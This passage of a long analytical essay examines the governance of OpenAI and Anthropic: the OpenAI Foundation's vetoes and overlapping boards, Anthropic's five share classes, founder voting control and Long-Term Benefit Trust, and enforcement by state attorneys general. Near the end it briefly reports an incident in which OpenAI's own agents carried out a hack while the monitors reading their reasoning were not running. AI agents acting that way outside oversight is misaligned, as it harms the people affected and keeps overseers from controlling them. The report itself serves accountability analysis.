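The Foundation has far more legal power than Ben & Jerry's directors had. It appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation, and only up to a third of the board in any 12-month period. The Foundation then picks the replacements, so Fried and Reiter expect this right to have little effect.

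The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. It also needs that approval to change its governance guidelines, alter the special shares through which the Foundation controls the board, or create other shares that carry votes on directors. These additional vetoes mostly protect the Foundation's own position.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, has the power that reaches furthest into OpenAI's daily business. It can require safeguards or stop a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor was its first chair, and Altman was a member. The chair must now be someone outside the company's board, which rules out both men. The current chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine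 learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and may observe the company's board meetings.

None of these powers is aimed at how AI's benefits are distributed. The Foundation has no specific veto over prices, dividends, executive pay or which customers get the best models. If it thought the company was keeping too much for shareholders, it could complain or replace the directors.

OpenAI's planned stock market listing could test even the powers the Foundation does have. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep them after the listing. Fried told Gioino that if investors object to the structure, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

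### Two boards with nearly the same members

That last step is awkward because the two boards overlap. In early September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

California and Delaware had anticipated part of this problem. Within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards, so neither counted toward the required two. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with the planned listing.

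On September 9 OpenAI named Paul Christiano to the OpenAI Foundation's board. He is a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but according to the Foundation's notice he is only a non-voting observer there. OpenAI therefore seems to have met the condition about seven weeks before the deadline.

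Christiano appears to add real independence to the board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded a nonprofit research center, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. According to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026), he wrote on joining that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, something few new directors say about their own company.

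But Kolter and Christiano are only two of the Foundation's 11 directors. If its board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, they need four colleagues from the company's board to join them. To overrule the company, those four would have to vote against a board they belong to, and perhaps against a decision they already supported there.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and the business aligned and to avoid fragmented governance. The argument has some merit because directors who follow the business closely may be less likely to misjudge the staff, as the board did in 2023. However, they are also less likely to notice when they have started to define the mission by what suits the business.

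### Directors with business ties

Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- **Sam Altman** has investments in companies that are OpenAI's partners or suppliers, including the energy company Helion.
- **Bret Taylor** runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- **Adam D'Angelo** runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
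- **Adebayo Ogunlesi**'s investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- **David Vélez** and **Robin Vince** run banks that buy OpenAI's products.

These ties give directors different interests. A director whose company buys from OpenAI would like lower prices, at least for companies like his own. A director who has invested in data centers gains when OpenAI spends more on computing. For distribution, the likelier problem is that several directors sympathize with large corporate customers, and none with individual subscribers, when the board decides who gets early access or a discount.

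OpenAI's restructuring agreements require a majority of its directors to be independent, but the board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgment. Altman is the only director who is also an employee, so OpenAI easily meets the requirement if only employees are ruled out. It would have failed in September if any business tie also ruled a director out, since six of the nine directors had one.

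Not For Private Gain also could not confirm that the company had set up the audit committee of independent directors that the agreements call for. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reported in July that Vince, one of OpenAI's customers, would chair an audit committee, so it probably exists. A contract with OpenAI may be too small to sway a large bank's chief executive much, but OpenAI has not published the standard it uses to judge such cases.

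### The committee's staff and record

Part-time directors can't examine a frontier model by themselves. They need staff to read test results, question engineers and notice what a report leaves out. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires included a chief financial officer and people to lead its grants for health and AI resilience. As of September it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff assigned to oversee the company.

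The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract for this is not public. Some of OpenAI's employees may be helping the committee without outsiders knowing. That would be better than no help, although employees on loan would probably own shares in the company and expect to return to their old managers.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the arrangement rather differently from the agreements when he testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to read too much into this, but he did not mention the Foundation's duty to check the company's safety decisions.

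Kolter's testimony at the same trial was more encouraging. He said that his committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had held up releases on other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's guardians sometimes use their power.

It is hard to say how much the delays count as evidence, because Kolter did not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes. Accepting a three-month delay without complaint would suggest that the company respects its guardians, but it may accept a three-day delay simply because it does not mind. The absence of conflict could also mean that the committee asked only for things it expected to get.

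The security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was a harder test of this oversight, and the committee's role in the events leading up to it is still unknown. Christiano, who understands the technology well, has since joined the committee. It would be stronger if it also had a few full-time investigators who reported to it and owned no OpenAI shares.

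## Protection from shareholders and control by founders

A company that takes votes away from its investors has to give them to someone else, usually far fewer people. That may protect a mission from investors who want higher profits, but it also leaves everyone dependent on the judgment of whoever holds the votes. Most investors want returns, so a company that answers to them is fairly predictable. A company that answers to one founder, or to seven, may behave much better or much worse, and outsiders can do little about it.

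When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, and its founders held a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes Anthropic's five classes of stock, and Zvi adds that the company's public benefit fund will hold Class N shares.

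| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

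A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. If Google sold its stake on the open market, the buyers would get votes that Google never had.

The Class F share's votes adjust so that they always make up 50.1% of the total, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If the Class A shares have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has about 1,004, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the Class F share's votes double too. Founder LLC therefore avoids the gradual loss of control that founders with ordinary ten-vote shares face when the company issues stock or they sell their own. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the arrangement had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

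The founders' vote was a late addition to the prospectus. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared its seven drafts and found no founder share in the first. Under that draft, the Trust would have elected most of the board, and public shareholders could have outvoted the founders on everything else. The column's author, a deal lawyer, approves of the timing because investors knew about the founders' control before they bought shares. By contrast, the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing and ended up in court.

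### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Most decisions need a simple majority, so any four of the seven can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the Amodeis voted together, they would need only two more votes. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

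Public shareholders can decide a vote only when the founders can't agree. In that case, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, and Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favor, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 in favor.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares freely. Financial Express reports that these shares give each founder 1.6% of the total vote. Combined with the Class F share, they give the seven founders about 61.3% of the vote when they agree.

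Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Financial Express reports that donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes, hold 4.6 million of these shares. They were worth about $449 million at the first day's closing price. The shares are a tiny part of Anthropic, but they show that a founder can keep the votes on shares whose value goes to charity.

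According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose her place in the LLC if she quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed "for cause". The limit on sales loosely ties her vote to a financial stake. The newspaper doesn't mention gifts, so the founders may be able to give away most of their shares and keep their places.

Anthropic's best argument for this much control is that caution costs money and ordinary shareholders might not tolerate it. The company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and it has decided not to build image and video generators so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. But it made those decisions before Founder LLC existed, when its investors were mostly large institutions that had chosen to back it. Public shareholders might be less patient, though nobody can know yet because the founders took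 the vote away before the public could use it.

### The Trust and its trustees

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Holders of Class A and Class F shares elect the other three, so in practice Founder LLC can choose them. The Trust needs all four of its seats for a majority, and Zvi cautions that the rules for one of them are more complicated than for the rest.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, adds that the Trust can stop company decisions. Libnanews describes a narrower role, in which the trustees appoint directors and give advice but don't set strategy or run anything.

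Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust is supposed to have five of them, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It seems to have had only three for part of 2026. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, listed them after a director's resignation in May:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, who chairs the Trust
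- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve

That list omits Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, although Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment in January. If three trustees decide by simple majority, two people can choose most of the board of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. The first group included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kingston worries that the current trustees know a good deal about foreign policy and economic disruption but less about losing control of AI. Zvi thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Bernanke did endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill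 everyone, so he presumably takes the danger seriously. But trustees also need to be able to judge whether an engineer's reassurance makes sense.

### Thirty-eight days with a majority

Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023 and gave its trustees the right to elect a growing number of directors. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), a partly automated check of claims against an older version of Anthropic's charter, dates the last step in this increase to November 2024. But Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's appointees made up a majority of the board until April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined.

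On May 22 Jay Kreps, another director elected by the Trust, stepped down. That left six directors, only three of them elected by the Trust. The seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The prospectus figures that Financial Express published in November include only six directors, so the Trust probably didn't have a sitting majority when Anthropic went public.

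Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie on the board, so a vacant seat gave him the power that the Trust was designed to hold. If the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter, even though he was one of the six.

In Anthropic's defense, it had promised a majority by 2027, so April 2026 was early. The Trust also decides whether to fill the fourth seat, and good candidates are scarce. Still, the prospectus describes a majority of the board's *authorized* seats, which a reader could easily take to mean a majority of sitting directors.

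The Trust's control over most of those seats makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, which lists its shares. Such companies don't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are not AI researchers. Liddell is a former White House official and former finance chief of Microsoft.

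### When the founders leave

The founders' vote has no expiry date, but if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. At the end of it, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The Straits Times reports that the founders' successors also count toward the minimum, so the arrangement could continue after the founders themselves have gone.

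Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, and the Trust will keep its four seats as long as it has its own share. Zvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. A hostile buyer couldn't get a majority of the board with the Trust in place. Even without the Trust, the buyer would have to win elections in two different years, because the board will be divided into three groups that serve overlapping three-year terms.

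Anthropic has also prepared for the Trust's share passing to a holder who isn't bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is limited, because those rules let a board give the public very little weight.

### Who can use the kill switch

According to Longterm Wiki, an older version of Anthropic's charter contained a kill switch that allowed the Trust's powers to be changed in two ways. One depended on stock held by the founders, with a 75% threshold. The other required 85% of the voting power.

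By October 2026 the charter no longer contained such an override, according to loops. Shareholders could convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one only if the Trust agreed. The writer inferred that any rule for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was not then public.

The listing then created a share with more than half the vote. The 85% threshold may no longer apply, but if it does, its effect depends largely on which votes count toward it. The founders hold about 22.4% of the Class A shares, and Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of the company.

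| Votes that count toward the 85% | Who could remove the Trust | Who could block removal |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, including Founder LLC's | The founders, with about 61% of the remaining votes | Founder LLC by itself |
| Class A shares only | All other Class A holders, with at least three founders | Any five founders |
| Class A and Class N shares | Nearly all shareholders, including Amazon or Google | Amazon and Google together |

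In the first case, the founders start with 61.3% and need another 23.7 points from the 38.7% held by others to reach the 85% threshold. Without Founder LLC, investors can't get past 49.9%. In the second case, outsiders hold 77.6% of the Class A shares. Two founders with 3.2% each would bring them to 84%, so they need a third. The third case is the least likely because Class N shares normally don't vote. If they did, Amazon's 14.7% would fall slightly short of a veto. In all three cases, shares that aren't voted would probably count against removal.

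Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees. Employees have a separate class of shares for such matters, Class E, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

If he is right, outside investors are no longer the main threat to the Trust. Before the listing, people worried that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's mission. Insiders now seem to hold that veto, and the employees with the most say are those who have promised to give the most away. They may well care more about the mission than a hedge fund would. But founders and staff also defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees could use their votes where OpenAI's had to threaten to resign.

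Suppose the Trust's directors hold back a model for a year, the share price falls by a third, and the founders think the delay is a mistake. Employees would have to choose between three trustees, most of whom they have probably never met, and seven founders they have worked with for years. Knowing this in advance, the trustees might ask for a three-month delay instead, and nobody outside would learn that the kill switch had affected the decision.

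### Is the Trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the Trust long predates the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic advertised the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety and the sharing of benefits ahead of profit, but it hadn't published the Trust's terms, and stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust.

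Anthropic has always called the Trust an experiment, and it is reasonable to want a way to end an experiment that goes wrong. A Trust that nobody could remove would also carry the risk Fried and Reiter describe, of guardians who do serious damage and whom nobody could stop. Investors now know from the prospectus what each class of shares does, who sits in Founder LLC and when its vote ends.

Those are decent answers to the complaint about secrecy, but they don't show that the Trust would win a dispute with the founders. Calling the Trust "powerless" goes too far, because it has the right to appoint and remove four directors, and a new majority could dismiss Dario Amodei the same day. The Trust is like a board chair whom the chief executive can remove with the staff's help. It has plenty of authority, but would lose most of it if the founders and employees were determined to get their way.

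During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers who contacted him that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He was right that it couldn't happen in the same way. OpenAI's guardians sat on its board, so they could fire Altman directly. Anthropic's trustees would normally have to replace directors first, which gives everyone time to object. But that delay helps the founders organize a response at least as much as it helps the trustees think.

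### Does the Trust's purpose cover who gains?

The Trust has the same purpose as the company, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance quotes in full: to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". It doesn't mention income, ownership, prices or access. "Humanity" surely includes people who can't afford a subscription, so a trustee could argue that an AI whose gains went to a few thousand shareholders had failed the purpose. Another trustee could argue with equal justification that safe AI benefits humanity however the profits are divided.

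The Trust's only formal tool is its choice of directors. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to sell its best model at cost in the poorest countries, they couldn't order it to, but they could ask their four directors to support the plan and replace any who refused. The law would allow the new board to approve it. But the trustees would have to care enough about the issue to remove directors over it, and the founders and staff, who own a large part of the company, would have a financial reason to side with the other shareholders.

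The current trustees may be better equipped to consider how AI's gains are shared than to address the question the Trust was mainly designed for. They include a central banker and a global health leader, who have spent their careers on jobs, prices and access to treatment. Judging whether a model is behaving deceptively takes a different skill. If the trustees want to influence how the gains are shared, they will have to do it through appointments.

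Anthropic's public benefit fund, its largest gift to the public, deals with distribution more directly. The fund will hold Class N shares, so it will benefit if Anthropic becomes more valuable but will have no ordinary vote on what the company does.

### One founder and no guardian

Meta and SpaceX are also protected from shareholders, but neither has a trust or foundation to check the person who holds the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has more than 80% at SpaceX. Either man could give his company's best model to every school in the world. Other shareholders might sue or sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote him.

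Founder control can also protect a company from shareholders who want more caution. For years, activist shareholders used Meta's annual meetings to raise concerns about children's safety, and Meta resisted them. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg hold only about 40% of the votes, so even together they couldn't have passed a proposal he opposed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg, with a 13% stake, would bear about $2.3 billion of that, and the other shareholders would bear the remaining $15.7 billion.

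The gap between Zuckerberg's voting power and his economic stake may soon widen. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders one new nonvoting Class C share per share they own. If Zuckerberg then sold or gave away all his Class C shares, his economic stake would fall from about 13% to 6.5%, but he would still have 60% of the votes. A mistake that cost Meta $18 billion would then cost him about $1.2 billion. A stockholder has challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Legal 500 expects Meta to do better there than Cloudflare, because the charter already gave Zuckerberg control. Facebook, as Meta was then called, dropped a similar plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

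Musk owns a much larger share of SpaceX, so he bears much more of any loss he causes. That should make him more careful with the company's money, but it gives him no particular reason to be careful with the public's interests.

Anthropic's structure is less concentrated than either of these. No single founder can change the company's direction alone, and the founders' vote doesn't fill most of the board seats. But four allies at Anthropic have a more durable majority than Zuckerberg does, because as long as they stay in the LLC, selling or giving away their own shares doesn't reduce the weight of the Class F share.

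### DeepMind's bid for independence

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London lab that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010, and agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They thought that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

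Google ended the talks in 2021. According to Olson, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. In April 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It had bought the lab and covered its losses, £477 million in 2019 alone, and DeepMind was asking it to give up control of the results. The founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. They had accepted Google's money before asking for the safeguard, while OpenAI and Anthropic set up their safeguards before raising most of their money.

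Google DeepMind's leaders get their authority from Alphabet, which can take it back. The current leaders may care about the public as much as anyone at Anthropic does, but they have no trust or foundation that could help them refuse an order to release a model early or reserve the best version for Google's own products.

### A successor who doesn't share the mission

Founder control looks most attractive when people admire the founder, so it helps to imagine someone else in charge. Suppose that in 2035 control of each company passes to Vera, who thinks that talk of benefiting humanity was always marketing. She wants to charge as much as possible and keep the best models for a few favored customers.

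If Vera inherited Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta, she might also inherit his control of the company. Facebook told investors in its 2012 prospectus that if Zuckerberg died, his shares would go to the people or entities he had chosen. If the shares kept their ten votes each, Vera could elect a board that agreed with her, but if they dropped to one vote each, she would have about 13% of the votes and need other shareholders' support.

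The extra votes matter less at SpaceX because Musk's stake, about 42% before the listing, would come close to a majority even at one vote per share, and many small shareholders never vote. At Alphabet, neither Larry Page nor Sergey Brin has a majority alone, so an heir to one of them would need support from the other founder or from a large number of public shareholders. None of the three companies has a guardian who could object that Vera had abandoned the mission, and she wouldn't break any promise in their charters.

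At Anthropic, Vera would begin with one founder's place in the LLC, if she qualified as a successor at all. She would need to persuade three other members before she could direct the Class F share, which would let her choose three of the seven directors. The Trust's four directors could still outvote them and refuse to make her chief executive. To gain more control, she would need a vacancy among those four, trustees who sympathized with her, or enough employees to help the founders overrule the Trust. This would be much harder than inheriting a block of shares. But trustees choose their own successors, so two or three poor appointments over a decade could make it possible without anybody breaking a rule.

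OpenAI has no controlling founder share to inherit, so Vera could only become its chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation could have her dismissed, and its safety committee could stop her models. Her best strategy would be to win over a majority of the Foundation's directors, most of whom would probably sit with her on the company's board. If she succeeded, other shareholders could do little, because the Foundation would replace any directors they removed. Employees could still threaten to leave, but when they did so in 2023, it was to demand the chief executive's return.

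## Enforcement from outside the company

If someone like Vera won over the OpenAI Foundation's directors, nobody else inside OpenAI would have both the power and the duty to stop her. A court might stop her, but only if someone with legal standing brought a case.

### Who may bring a case

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. Courts generally give it to people with a personal stake, such as lost money or a broken contract, and refuse it to people who merely object that someone has broken the law. A promise to benefit all of humanity is hard to enforce under this rule because no beneficiary has a stake that differs from anyone else's. A court would almost certainly turn away a teacher in Malawi who sued because she can't afford ChatGPT, even though she is one of the intended beneficiaries. One practical reason for the rule is that a charity anyone could sue would spend its money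 on legal defense.

For charities, the law gives the state attorney general the job of suing on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar role, which extends to charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so both attorneys general oversee it. Voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect one of the two officials who represent beneficiaries worldwide.

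No public official has the job of enforcing a PBC's mission, and mainly shareholders can sue. OpenAI's company and its Foundation have the same mission, but the attorneys general can enforce it directly only against the Foundation. They can still influence the company indirectly. According to *Not For Private Gain*, they can intervene if the Foundation's directors appoint company directors who undermine the mission, or fail to remove them. They can also act if the Safety and Security Committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

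A complaint about who gains from AI would have to take the same route. If OpenAI tripled its prices in poor countries, an attorney general who objected would have to argue that the Foundation's directors breached their duty by not removing the people responsible. The directors could answer that the extra profit would pay for medical research, and a judge would probably be reluctant to second-guess them.

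### How OpenAI's restructuring became a bargain

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have removed even this indirect route. A PBC would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff to support health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder without control, so the attorneys general would have lost their say over the business too.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have asked a court to block OpenAI's deal because the nonprofit's rights were charitable property. SoftBank's money depended on completing the deal. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan got out. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

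On April 9, 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets. On May 5 OpenAI gave up the part of the plan that its critics most disliked by announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

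It is unclear who deserves credit for the change. Jennings's office attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, while OpenAI said at the time that it had also listened to civic leaders. The petition came less than four weeks before the announcement, but Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months.

OpenAI also had bargaining power, because it could leave California. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of the state if it obstructed the company's plans, although the company said it had no plans to leave. After the deal was reached, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside the protection of safety and charitable assets. Six of the nine introductory paragraphs in the agreement with the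 California Attorney General concern OpenAI's ties to the state, including its jobs and taxes. Bonta was bargaining for humanity, but as a state official he also had an interest in keeping a large employer in California.

The promise to stay is weaker than it sounds because it is subject to both boards' legal duties and to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission. The Foundation also only has to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a move.

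OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025, and its agreement with California is dated October 27. Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed it as "a hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The last steps were quick, but Bonta's office had been investigating for a year and a half.

The nonprofit's expected share of OpenAI grew substantially during the negotiations. In January 2025 the press reported that it would get a stake of about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. It ended up with 26%. At OpenAI's October valuation of about $500 billion, the difference was worth $35 billion to $85 billion. The attorneys general can't take credit for the whole increase, since the January figure was only a rumor, but no regulator had similar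 influence over who would own Anthropic or Meta.

### Twenty commitments

Not For Private Gain counts 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Number | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Control and board independence | 5 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and must approve certain changes; a second director serves only on the Foundation's board; most company directors are independent; independent directors run key committees |
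| Mission and duties | 5 | The company has the Foundation's mission and publishes the OpenAI Charter; the Foundation's directors serve the mission and the public; the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose; directors on both boards take yearly training |
| Safety | 5 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security; the Safety and Security Committee has oversight, an outside chair and the power to halt releases; OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
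| Reporting | 2 | The company publishes a yearly report on its progress; leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general |
| Staffing | 1 | The company gives the Foundation staff, technology and other resources free of charge |
| Notice | 1 | The Foundation gives 21 days' warning before agreeing to major changes |
| Location | 1 | Both headquarters stay in California |

None of the 20 sets a price, guarantees anyone access, limits payments to shareholders or fixes how much of OpenAI the Foundation must own. Three relate to sharing benefits, but only in general terms. The mission refers to all humanity, the Charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" among its principles, and the Foundation must use its assets for its charitable purpose.

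A separate condition covered the size of the Foundation's stake. Bonta agreed not to object partly because OpenAI represented that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". That condition applied only to the division of ownership in October 2025, and it does not stop the Foundation's share from shrinking as OpenAI issues new stock.

The staffing commitment may be the most useful one for distributing AI's benefits, though nobody seems to have written it for that purpose. It covers OpenAI's models and research as well as its employees, and if the two boards disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. A determined Foundation could ask for free computing and model access to run, say, a diagnostic service for rural clinics, and its board could overrule any objection from the company that this went beyond "reasonable"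 support.

The California agreement is a contract between OpenAI and the attorney general, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Members of the public are not parties to it, and it contains no schedule of fines. The two sides can end it at any time by agreeing in writing, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI without anyone else's approval. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal "full of holes".

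One of the larger gaps involves the special Class N shares that give the Foundation control. The Foundation keeps its vetoes and its power to appoint directors only while it holds these shares, and the agreement lets its own board decide whether to give them up. The directors would still owe a duty to the mission, and the attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice, because giving up the shares looks like a change of control. But the attorney general could not veto the decision, and would have to persuade a court in time to stop it.

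### What outsiders can check

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published a review of how well OpenAI had kept the 20 commitments. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) and Encode AI. They opposed the original plan and still call the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so their favorable ratings are more persuasive than their unfavorable ones.

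They rated OpenAI compliant on five commitments and "presumed compliant" on eight more. "Presumed" mostly means nobody outside has seen evidence either way. For example, OpenAI's leaders presumably hold the required meetings with the attorneys general, but no information about the meetings is public.

The other seven ratings were less favorable:

- **Potentially noncompliant:** the mission-only rule on safety, resources for the Foundation, and the independent majority on the company's board.
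- **Partially compliant:** the protection of teenagers and others, where OpenAI has taken some steps but faces lawsuits, including one from Florida's attorney general.
- **Uncertain:** the conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees.
- **Not yet due:** the second Foundation-only director and the annual report.

Paul Christiano's appointment has since settled the question of the second director. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile campaign document marking the agreement's first anniversary, accepts this but calls the appointment the bare minimum.

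The rating on the mission-only rule is based largely on the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", and the company took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible. This is good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the rule, which binds directors and not engineers. Board minutes might settle the matter, and an attorney general, unlike campaigners, can demand them.

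In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the company's charity, became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying their part from company funds, while OpenAI's contribution came from the Foundation. Helping workers fits the Foundation's mission, so this may be proper. But if the company would have paid without the Foundation, the public gained nothing from the Foundation's money, and OpenAI's other shareholders avoided their share of the cost.

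OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake, without explaining whose shares it would use. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner would lose in proportion to its stake, and the Foundation would lose a little over $9 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation, it would lose the whole $43 billion and the investors would lose nothing. An attorney general could challenge the second arrangement as a misuse of charitable property. Supervision of charities can affect distribution in this way, but it is much better at stopping others from taking a charity's property than at making a company share more.

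### The annual report

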